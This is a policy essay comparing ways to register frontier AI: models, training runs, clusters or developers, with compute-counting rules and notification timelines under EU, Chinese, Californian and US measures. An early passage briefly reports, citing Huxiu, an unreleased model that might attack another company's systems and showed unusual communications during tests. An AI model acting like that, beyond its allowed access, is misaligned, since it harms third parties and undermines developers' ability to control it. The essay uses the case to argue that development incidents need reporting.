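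The models were in internal testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that these definitions leave it unclear whether the Act's duties apply to an unreleased model, however dangerous.

The Commission holds that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This works well enough for a model the developer intends to sell, because the notice just comes before the model reaches the market. The rule is harder to apply to a model that a company builds only for its own researchers. If that model never reaches the market, the company can argue that it never became a provider of that model and had nothing to report.

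A rule tied to the training run would avoid this argument. Under the Commerce draft, companies had to report any run above 10^26 FLOP in the quarterly email, whatever they meant to do with the result. Officials would have learned that a large model was on the way, but not that it might attack another company's systems. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications by the model during tests in May and let training continue. Neither an entry filed before training nor one filed at release would have contained that information. To learn of it in time, a government would also need to require companies to report incidents during development.

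### A registry of data centres

No government has a working registry of AI clusters. The closest is the EU's database of data centres, which the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 established. Every year, owners and operators must report on each data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The report includes the operator, municipality, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use.

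This threshold is much lower than the American one. A server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts would supply roughly 400 such chips, while the executive order's threshold was about 100,000. It is also easier to apply, because an operator can read the installed power from the equipment's specifications without having to decide whether two groups of machines are connected closely enough to make one cluster.

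But the database would do little to help find a large training run. It does not record what chips a data centre contains, so a bank's servers and an AI developer's look alike if they use the same amount of power. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Reports arrive once a year, and a developer could install a cluster and finish training on it between reports. The public sees only national and EU totals, because the Commission keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

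Reporting has also been incomplete. Many operators missed the first deadline, in September 2024, even though data centres are large buildings with grid connections that the authorities can identify. Their owners had no particular reason to hide them from an energy survey. This suggests that a new registry of clusters would also start with many gaps, mostly from ignorance or delay, so inspectors could not treat every missing entry as suspicious.

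A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs well over 100 megawatts, more than 200 times the European threshold. A government interested only in clusters of that size would have far fewer owners to pursue than the energy authorities do, and could concentrate on finding the large clusters missing from the register.

### China's list of services

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, reviewed the world's model registries in 2024 and called China's the earliest and most comprehensive. China began with rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video on a social media app. A company must file an algorithm within ten working days of offering it to the public if the algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. The filing names the provider, describes where it uses the algorithm and includes a self-assessment.

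Later rules extended the duty to software that generates images, voices or text, and in 2023 to generative AI services such as chatbots. Providers of these services must also complete a security assessment. For a chatbot aimed at the public, the filing is therefore much closer to a licence than to the plain registration McKernon and colleagues proposed.

The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. By comparison, the US Department of Commerce expected at most 15 companies to report. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model can go through a simpler local registration, so the Chinese authorities distinguish between a new model and a new use of an existing one.

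China's authorities get a broad view of what the public can use, which suits their main concern with what people see and read. They learn much less about development. A company could train a very large model for its own engineers without having to file under these rules, even though a small chatbot with a large audience must file. The rules have no compute threshold, so the filings also don't separate the few models near the frontier from the hundreds of ordinary products.

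The EU plans its own product list for AI systems in sensitive fields such as employment and education. Convergence Analysis describes the list as fairly light, closer to a directory of contacts than a system of oversight. The EU has postponed its rules for most of these systems until December 2027.

### From registration to publication in California

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill had a compute threshold and an unusually clear rule about when a modified model becomes a new one. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have been a separate covered model, while one altered with less would have been a "derivative" of the original.

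The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the next round of state bills, which put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, partly to the controversy over SB 1047. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning toward that total, so the developer in the earlier example could not avoid the law by calling pre-training and post-training separate runs.

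SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, but it does not create a registry in the usual sense. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state receives some information that the public doesn't, including reports of serious safety incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of how the largest developers assess the risks of internal use.

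These summaries cover part of what the European rule may miss. But they describe the developer's assessment of risk, and officials might not learn how many unreleased models the company has or how it trained them. It is also too early to judge compliance, because California's emergency services office, which receives the reports, does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027.

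Other states are moving in a similar direction. According to Huxiu, an Illinois law explicitly regulates development, among other activities, although the main duty to disclose still begins with deployment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. These frameworks typically describe how a company behaves across all its models, so they are a poor substitute for a registry when a government wants to know whether a particular training run has begun.

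### Access before release in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials would use the time to look for weaknesses that matter to national security. A draft in May reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), but the president withdrew it over concerns about competition with China.

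The order's unit is the "covered frontier model", and its timing is tied to release. It goes further than the 2023 order in one respect, because officials can examine the model itself instead of relying on a company's description. But it applies much later in a model's development and, like any rule tied to release, misses abandoned training runs and models that a company keeps for internal use.

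The order stops short of licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains how the difference quickly blurred in practice. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may not see a request for early access as entirely voluntary.

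Hadfield wanted a registry partly so that governments could shut off dangerous models. Here export law gave the government that power without a registry. This weakens the claim that officials need a registry to take a model off the market, at least when they already know the developer and the product. A registry would matter more for a model they had never heard of.

In November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models companies have submitted, or whether officials have found problems that the developers had missed.

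### The bills before Congress

Congress has several proposals to put oversight on a firmer legal basis. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, as Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The bill's main duties fall on companies. Large frontier developers would have to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

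This is close to the approach of Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would regulate developers once they reach a certain size. How size is measured affects which developers are covered. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers, while the earlier draft required revenue above $50 million before a company counted as a frontier developer at all. A new company with rich investors and few customers could have trained a leading model without meeting that definition. A threshold based on spending or training compute would not have this gap.

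The sponsors have since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival proposals have appeared. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares all three as they stood in early December, when none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In July, the Foundation for American Innovation described an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

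Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It therefore uses the model as its unit of oversight and licensing as its method. This should make evasion harder for models sold openly, but not for those kept for internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn of a training run from staff and computer records even if no one had registered it, and they could see how the company used a model before release. But an evaluator at one company couldn't discover a run that the government had overlooked at another, a problem that a cluster registry would address. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for a developer to complete six 90-day runs.

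## Measuring and delimiting a model, a run and a cluster

A registry works only if developers and officials agree on what counts as one entry. For models, they have to decide how much change makes a new one. For training runs, the hard part is deciding which computation to include, and for clusters, which chips belong together.

### When a new version needs a new entry

OpenAI used the name GPT-3 for many models. In 2020 it described eight, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each trained separately on 300 billion tokens. It sold access to four sizes, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Over the next two years it trained further versions to follow instructions and write code. Two of these, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, kept the Davinci name, but OpenAI counted them in a newer series, GPT-3.5, which also included the first model behind ChatGPT. An outsider could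 not have worked out from the names which versions came from the same pre-training run.

McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a whole family of models once. The developer would have to make a full new filing after a 20% increase and start a new family after two years. Small updates would then require little paperwork, but officials would have to measure the 20% from the last full filing. If they measured training compute and compared each version only with the one before, a developer could double the total through four updates of 19% each without making a new full filing.

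The two-year limit is easier to apply but rather arbitrary. If the two years had started when OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, text-davinci-002, released in March 2022, would have counted as part of the GPT-3 family. ChatGPT's model, released in November 2022, would have started a new family, although both models came from the GPT-3.5 series.

The European Commission's definition, as described earlier, gives one model for each large pre-training run. The eight sizes of GPT-3 would therefore be eight models, and a version of Davinci that OpenAI had merely trained to follow instructions would add none. (Only the largest, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, passes 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose.)

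A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's test, this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator is that the modification used compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of new data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed number of FLOP would treat large and small models unequally.

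Few modifications use anywhere near a third of the original model's training compute, as the Commission accepts. For Llama 3.1 405B, another company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach that threshold. Erben and colleagues looked at Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built from that model. The stage that trained it on preferred answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 80,000 of the original training compute. Overall test scores rose only slightly, but Erben and colleagues warn that techniques that use so little compute can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for risk. The one-third rule measures how much compute a company used, which is easy to define but may be a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed.

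The rule also has an awkward fallback if the second company doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it. The limit then becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. Suppose the original developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and kept this secret. A company that knew the figure could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP before becoming a provider, while one that couldn't find out or estimate it would take on a provider's duties at about a ninetieth of that amount because of the original developer's secrecy.

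### Two ways to estimate training compute

The formula given earlier, C = N × L × H × U, is a hardware-based estimate, since it starts from the chips and how long they run. The parameter-based estimate starts from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. For the largest GPT-3 model, 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

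The formula omits some of the computation that relates the tokens in a text to each other, and this computation grows with the length of the text. The omission makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

A much larger error is possible with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with only the active parameters, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but 6 × 10^25 with all of them, which is above it. Erben and colleagues count only active parameters, which is right if the aim is to count the operations that the chips perform.

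The hardware-based estimate can go wrong in a similar way. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Someone who measures utilisation against the 16-bit speed and then multiplies by the 8-bit speed will roughly double the result. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, but the estimator still has to use the speed for the format the developer chose.

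For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, Erben and colleagues found that estimates from the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission lets providers choose either method and asks for an estimate that they judge, as best they can, to be accurate to within 30%. Two honest companies could therefore do identical runs, choose different methods and end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

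Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and combine them. Having both also helps an inspector test a declaration. However, their main text recommends the geometric mean, while their annex recommends the harmonic mean. If the estimates were 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean would be about 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean 9.6 × 10^24. The developer would then have to notify the Commission only if the geometric mean were used, because the harmonic mean falls below the 10^25 threshold. This is a small slip in a careful study, but a regulator would have to correct it before using the method.

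These problems don't make training compute a bad measure. The thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart, and a 40% error rarely matters for a model far from a threshold. Disagreements over what to include can change the total by much more than that.

### Which computation to include

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count only computation that directly changes the final model's weights, or that produces training material which depends on the model's current state and would be of little use for another model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly all computation the developer uses for the project, because a developer could otherwise move work into exempt activities.

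| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples | Leave out if reusable | Count |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Leave out | Leave out | Count, unless others published it for free |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | Leave out | Usually leave out | Count |
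| Ready-made weights built into the model | Count | Depends on how the developer combines them | Count, unless others published them for free |
| Attempts the model makes during reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |

**Restarts.** Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour. The developer then resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and usually loses little work. When Meta trained Llama 3, failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1%. But a developer may also return to a much older checkpoint. If the developer of the 100,000-chip project discovers a fault on day 60 and returns to the weights from day 30, it discards about 10^26 FLOP of work.

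Casper and colleagues would count that lost month, while Erben and colleagues would treat it as a discarded branch. The Commission does not mention restarts, but it exempts computation that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", so the developer could probably leave the month out. Officials keeping a registry of runs would also have to decide whether this is one run or two. They could treat two jobs as one run whenever the later job starts from the earlier one's weights. This rule is simple, but it would make every later round of post-training part of the same run, so the run's entry would cover the same work as the model's.

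Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates the data with a model of the same size and keeps one sample in ten, it uses about 20 operations per parameter on generation for every six on training. A developer that used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train on such data would report about 1.7 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules, and 4 × 10^24 under those of Erben and colleagues if the data were reusable.

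Erben and colleagues give practical reasons for not counting the computation used to generate reusable data. A company can store the data, sell it and use it for other models, and an auditor may be unable to tell which model wrote it. One well-known data set contains answers from 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose their computation. Counting this computation would also penalise a developer for making its own data rather than buying the same data. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

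The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it is hard to distinguish from other public text. But a developer could use this exemption to reduce its total by publishing its own data set. Casper and colleagues sensibly suggest counting any data the same developer released within roughly the previous six months.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to argue that a distilled model's compute total should include the compute used to train its teacher. DeepSeek reported direct training costs of less than $6 million for V3, which left out the cost of R1, the reasoning model from which V3 learned. The case is less straightforward than they suggest, because DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3. Including each model's total in the other's would count some computation twice.

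Still, leaving out the teacher creates a gap. A developer could train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and sell only a small student whose own training might be far below the EU threshold. The developer might then argue that it never became a provider of the teacher. The Commission's guidelines do not settle the point, but the Commission could reply that a student and teacher from the same provider are versions of one model, since it mentions distillation among the techniques that led it to define "model" broadly.

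**Merged models.** Engineers can merge several models by averaging their weights or by building the models into a larger one. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts. The Commission would count the training of all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25. They reason that combining models mostly brings together abilities that already exist, though they admit that a developer could hide computation this way. For averaged models that started from a common base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the separate training of each model.

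In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. Most of the computation can go into the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind system that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in training and only 10^11 to learn from it. All three sets of rules would count the computation used for attempts, but the formula 6 × P × D would leave out nearly all of it. The hardware-based estimate includes this computation automatically, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation.

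If a developer trains a model continuously, its cumulative training compute will eventually pass any fixed threshold. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A registry of models can record the rising total, but a registry of runs has no start or end date to record. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice once the provider commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. A regulator would choose this period, which would be used in place of the run's start and end dates.

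Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that if models keep learning while customers use them, a regulator might have to count all the computation used to run them. The total would mostly reflect how popular a model is.

The rules also differ on whether to exempt safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify this to an auditor, because a threshold might otherwise discourage such work. Erben and colleagues oppose this exemption for training, since training that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too. The Commission exempts testing but makes no general exception for safety training.

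On the whole, the rules of Casper and colleagues are the hardest to exploit, but they require someone to decide which of a company's experiments belonged to which project. The Commission's rules are more practical. The rules of Erben and colleagues are the easiest to apply to today's methods, but their exemption for reusable data seems likely to leave more compute uncounted as developers rely more on text written by models.

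### One project, with one firm or two

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 for post-training. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. Because one firm does both, the Commission's guidelines treat the result as one model. Later development by the provider "forms part of the same model's lifecycle" (paragraph 23), and the cumulative total includes fine-tuning (paragraph 119). The firm must therefore notify the Commission.

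The 30% margin slightly weakens even this result. If the firm honestly estimated 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be close enough to the true figure to satisfy the accuracy rule and would have no reason to notify.

Now suppose one firm does the pre-training and publishes the weights, and a second, unconnected firm does the post-training. The first firm's model stays below the threshold. The second firm has used compute equal to 37.5% of the original training compute, which is more than a third, so under paragraph 63 it becomes the provider of the modified model.

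That doesn't yet mean the model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes this only if the original model already had it, so someone has to work out the new model's total training compute. Paragraph 121, which covers models made by combining weights or by starting from existing ones, states that "the training compute used to train the combined model weights should be included". On the most natural reading, the second firm adds the first firm's 8 × 10^24 FLOP to its own, reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and must notify. But "combined model weights" fits a merger of two models better than further training of one, and the guidelines have no worked example to settle the question.

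If the second firm uses slightly less computation, say 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, still above the threshold. But the modification now uses only 31% of the original model's computation, so the second firm does not normally become a provider. The first firm has no duty either, because its own model is below the threshold and the second firm did not act on its behalf. A single firm with the same figures would have to notify. This gap in the notification duty exists for any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

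Other counting rules treat this case differently. Erben and colleagues would add the original training to the later work, even across companies. Casper and colleagues would let the second firm ignore the weights it obtained for free and count only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but would treat the two firms as one developer if they had a formal partnership. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, so neither version of the project would pass the threshold.

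When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, post-training usually used very little compute compared with pre-training. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14% of pre-training compute. They also pointed out that developers may fine-tune the same model many times, and that measuring every version would be a burden. Leaving out post-training was a reasonable simplification then. In this example, post-training compute is 37.5% of pre-training compute, and leaving it out changes the result.

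A registry of training runs with the same threshold could miss this project altogether if, like the Commerce Department's draft, it let developers treat the two stages as separate runs. The result would be the same whether one firm or two did the work, but it would be wrong if the purpose is to find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Where a cluster ends

Chips are easier to count than versions of a model, but a rule still has to define which chips belong to one cluster. The 2023 US executive order covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". Their combined theoretical maximum capacity for training AI had to be at least 10^20 operations per second.

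The single-data-centre requirement is a problem for large campuses. Suppose an owner has two neighbouring buildings with 60,000 H100s in each. If the buildings count as one data centre, their capacity is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and the owner must report, but if they count as two, neither reaches the threshold. Developers also combine sites for training. Google used several data centres to train Gemini Ultra, which it announced about five weeks after President Biden signed the order.

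The Commerce Department's 2024 draft left out the words about a single data centre and raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. This makes it harder to avoid reporting by dividing chips between buildings, but it makes the word "transitively" more important. Machines are transitively connected if data can pass between them through a chain of fast links, even if they have no direct connection. This is sensible within one hall, because few machines in a large cluster are directly connected. Across a region, such a chain might join many of a cloud provider's buildings into one enormous cluster, even if no customer ever used them for one job. The owner could object that cables between distant sites are not "data center networking", and the official would still need a rule about distance.

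It is also unclear whether the speed refers to one cable or to everything that connects two machines. A standard server with eight H100s has eight network connections of 400 gigabits per second each, so the difference hardly matters inside a training cluster. It matters much more between buildings, where an owner could deliberately keep the link just below the limit.

A slow link would not necessarily stop the two buildings from training one model. Sending a model with 10^12 parameters, at two bytes per parameter, over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 160 seconds. That would be too slow if the buildings had to exchange updates every few seconds, but hourly exchanges would take up less than 5% of the time. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method that lets groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges.

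The capacity condition is the best part of the definition because it doesn't depend on utilisation or the owner's plans. An owner and an inspector can both calculate capacity by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, but they need to agree on which rated speed to use. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers. It doubles both figures for "sparse" calculations, in which half of the numbers in each small group are zero. The order's threshold could therefore mean 100,000, 50,000 or 25,000 H100s. The Commerce draft excluded sparsity, which ruled out 25,000 but left the choice between the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds.

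Mixed chips make the choice of format more important. A cluster with 60,000 H100s and 100,000 of the older A100s has a capacity of about 9.1 × 10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, just below the threshold. With 8-bit numbers it has about 1.8 × 10^20. (The A100 does 8-bit work with integers, which the order also counted.)

When a training run uses several types of chip, the Commission calculates compute from their average speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This is accurate if all the chips run for the same time at the same utilisation. If the older chips are idle for half the run, the developer should calculate the compute for each type separately and add the results. A cluster registry doesn't need this correction because it records only the chips' potential performance.

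A simpler definition would count all the AI chips that one owner has on one site, whatever network connects them, and measure their computing power in a fixed number format. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses a similar definition, in which chips in the same place count as one cluster even without fast links. Such a registry would include some groups of chips that could never train a large model together. But two people with the same list of equipment would calculate the same total, provided the rule also defined the boundary of a site.

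### Making the developer the unit

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer most of these questions, but doubt that the answers would stay right for long. American states might also answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to keep each model just below the threshold. Regulators would have to audit training in detail to catch them, which would be costly for regulators and companies without making anyone much safer.

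A developer might use a large, registered model to invent a more efficient design, and then train a new model that falls below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should count because an earlier one helped to create it. The Commission's exemption for "lessons learnt by humans" does not clearly apply when a model does the research. If officials counted the older model's work, they would also have to decide how much of the design to credit to that model and how much to the company's staff.

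Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate a developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than a set amount a year on research and development of general AI models, for example $1 billion. The developer would regularly report important new capabilities and any dangerous tendencies, and would disclose major decisions between reports. Officials would not need to determine whether a decision concerned a new model, an old one or a combination of several. The duties could also cover matters that belong to no single model, such as protecting valuable research secrets or running checks on staff who might sabotage safety systems.

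Companies can be divided too, but courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one under banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. They say they have no very good answer for small developers that might one day build dangerous models cheaply.

Several arguments against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for regulating developers come from work that does not address it directly. Erben and colleagues were answering the researcher Sara Hooker, who criticised compute thresholds in 2024, and Heim and Koessler wrote a year before the proposal appeared.

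Erben and colleagues note that training costs have no standard measure either. It is unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year. They were discussing the cost of a single model, but the same problems apply to a company's annual research budget. A budget is also harder to measure because a company might use chips for four years after buying them, or divide them between research and serving customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would therefore replace disputes about how to count operations with disputes about how to count spending. That may still be an improvement, since accountants have more practice with such questions and leading developers may spend enough to exceed the threshold under any reasonable accounting method.

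Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold can be useful without catching every dangerous model. They want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they rely on the Commission's power to designate smaller ones individually. Heim and Koessler, who also want the threshold to be only a first filter, add that a developer using a given method can't reduce training compute without making the model less capable. A cloud provider can also help check how much compute was used without seeing the developer's secrets.

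These replies deal better with the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger than with the objection that models are hard to tell apart. Heim and Koessler handled the problem of versions by ignoring post-training, which is no longer convincing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal leaves open what each company should list. They would let a developer draw the boundaries between its own models for some purposes, such as publishing a description of how each should behave. If a registry allowed this, an inspector could not tell whether an entry was missing.

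Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed approach in which a developer comes under the law once it has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The compute threshold would apply only once to each company. After a developer had clearly passed it, nobody would need to argue over whether a later version used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting disputes would affect only companies nearing the threshold for the first time. This is probably the most useful result of the debate for a registry of models or runs, though such a registry would still need rules about what counts as a separate entry.

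### The growth of inference

A developer can now make a model perform better by letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and choose among them. OpenAI's o1 made this approach prominent in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training but beat many leading models at programming and mathematics. In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Ansari adds two reasons: software that turns models into agents, and compression that lets models fit on consumer hardware.

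Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. The numbers are illustrative, and the saving probably varies a good deal between tasks. But a hundredfold difference would exceed the safety margin that Heim and Koessler recommended. Given estimates that improvements after pre-training could have the same effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute, they proposed lowering thresholds by about a factor of ten to allow for future progress.

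Adding inference to the total would not solve this. Inference compute depends on how many people use a model and what they ask it, so the same weights would have a different total every day. Erben and colleagues exclude customers' use for a different reason, which is that it happens downstream and their threshold is aimed at the model's developer. They would count inference techniques only where a developer builds them into training. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for a first selection, but the selection will miss more models than Heim and Koessler expected.

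This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of compute thresholds, but it also creates a problem for their alternative, a threshold based on research spending. A company could download someone else's weights, run them on a very large number of chips and stay below the threshold because it spends little on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a threshold based on computing spending instead, which would include this company but might also include a business that merely has many customers.

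A cluster registry seems better placed to cover inference, because a cluster's capacity is the same whether its chips train a model or run one. Yet the American definition was designed with training in mind. Inference does not need all the chips in one place, and Erben and colleagues note that companies can run it more efficiently from smaller sites spread over a wide area. An owner with 100,000 H100s split evenly among ten distant sites would have 10^19 FLOP/s at each, a tenth of the order's threshold, and would report nothing. To include that owner, a government would have to lower the threshold for each site or add up all the chips that a company controls. Adding up the chips would make the company a unit of oversight again, even in a registry of clusters.

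## Development timelines and the warning each unit gives

A developer finds out gradually how large a training run will be, and a registry could require an entry at any stage. Erben and colleagues set out six points at which the developer learns more. Companies keep their schedules private, so the timings are approximate and rest partly on informal conversations with staff.

| Point | Time | What the developer knows | What a regulator could do |
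|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate number of parameters, most computation available | Recruit evaluators, ask about security |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough size, amount of data, draft training plan | Make a first estimate of training compute |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Ask for predictions of the model's abilities |
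| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips set aside | Check the estimate and question the developer before most of the spending |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual use of chips | Compare it with the plan |
| Completion | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Exact training compute | Test the model |

### From a plan to a finished model

During infrastructure planning, the developer knows little beyond the most it could spend. Officials could use a notice at this stage to hire people or ask how the developer will protect the model's weights. They would also receive many plans that later change or are abandoned.

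The estimate is still rough at the design stage. Suppose the developer expects 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 10^14 tokens of data, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the parameter-based formula. If each figure could still change by 50% in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 7.5 × 10^25 to 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so nobody could yet tell whether the run will pass a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The developer then trains a series of small models with increasing amounts of computation and extrapolates from them to the large run. These scaling experiments determine the training settings and provide the first real evidence of how good the large model might be. Erben and colleagues mention that regulators could ask the developer to predict the large model's test results before full training, then compare the predictions with the actual results. If the predictions are badly wrong, the developer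 doesn't understand its own model very well, and regulators might impose extra requirements.

Once training has started, officials can measure chip use directly, but by then the developer has committed a lot of money and will be reluctant to stop. Officials have to wait months longer for a finished model.

### Why Erben and colleagues favour notice at commitment

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers file when they commit chips to pre-training. By then, a developer has a reliable estimate of the computation the run will need and hasn't yet used most of it. It could report how many chips it has allocated to each phase, the utilisation and number format it expects, the reasoning behind its estimate, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a schedule with milestones. An official could then use the milestones to ask on day 45 whether the run is on schedule.

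The study gives inconsistent figures for how much warning this provides. In its table, the commitment comes a few days to two weeks before training. According to its summary, developers typically know one to three weeks ahead that they will pass the threshold, and usually finalise chip allocation three to four weeks ahead.

These differences matter when a developer has two weeks to file, as under the EU's Article 52. A developer that knows 28 days before training begins that it must file has to do so at least 14 days before the start. One that knows only three days before can file as late as day 11 of training, when the 100,000-chip project described earlier would already have used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

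On a bigger cluster, the run could be over by then. The largest data centre tracked by the research institute Epoch AI is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. If all of it ran one job at 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. A rule that required the notice before training starts would avoid this problem.

Erben and colleagues list the short preparation time as the main drawback of filing at commitment. This is serious for a regulator that wants to question or stop a run before it begins, but much less so for one that wants to test the finished model. If evaluators need four weeks to prepare, as in an example from the study, a notice filed ten days before a 90-day run gives them 100 days before training ends. Erben and colleagues would have the developer file again when training is complete and when the model is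 final.

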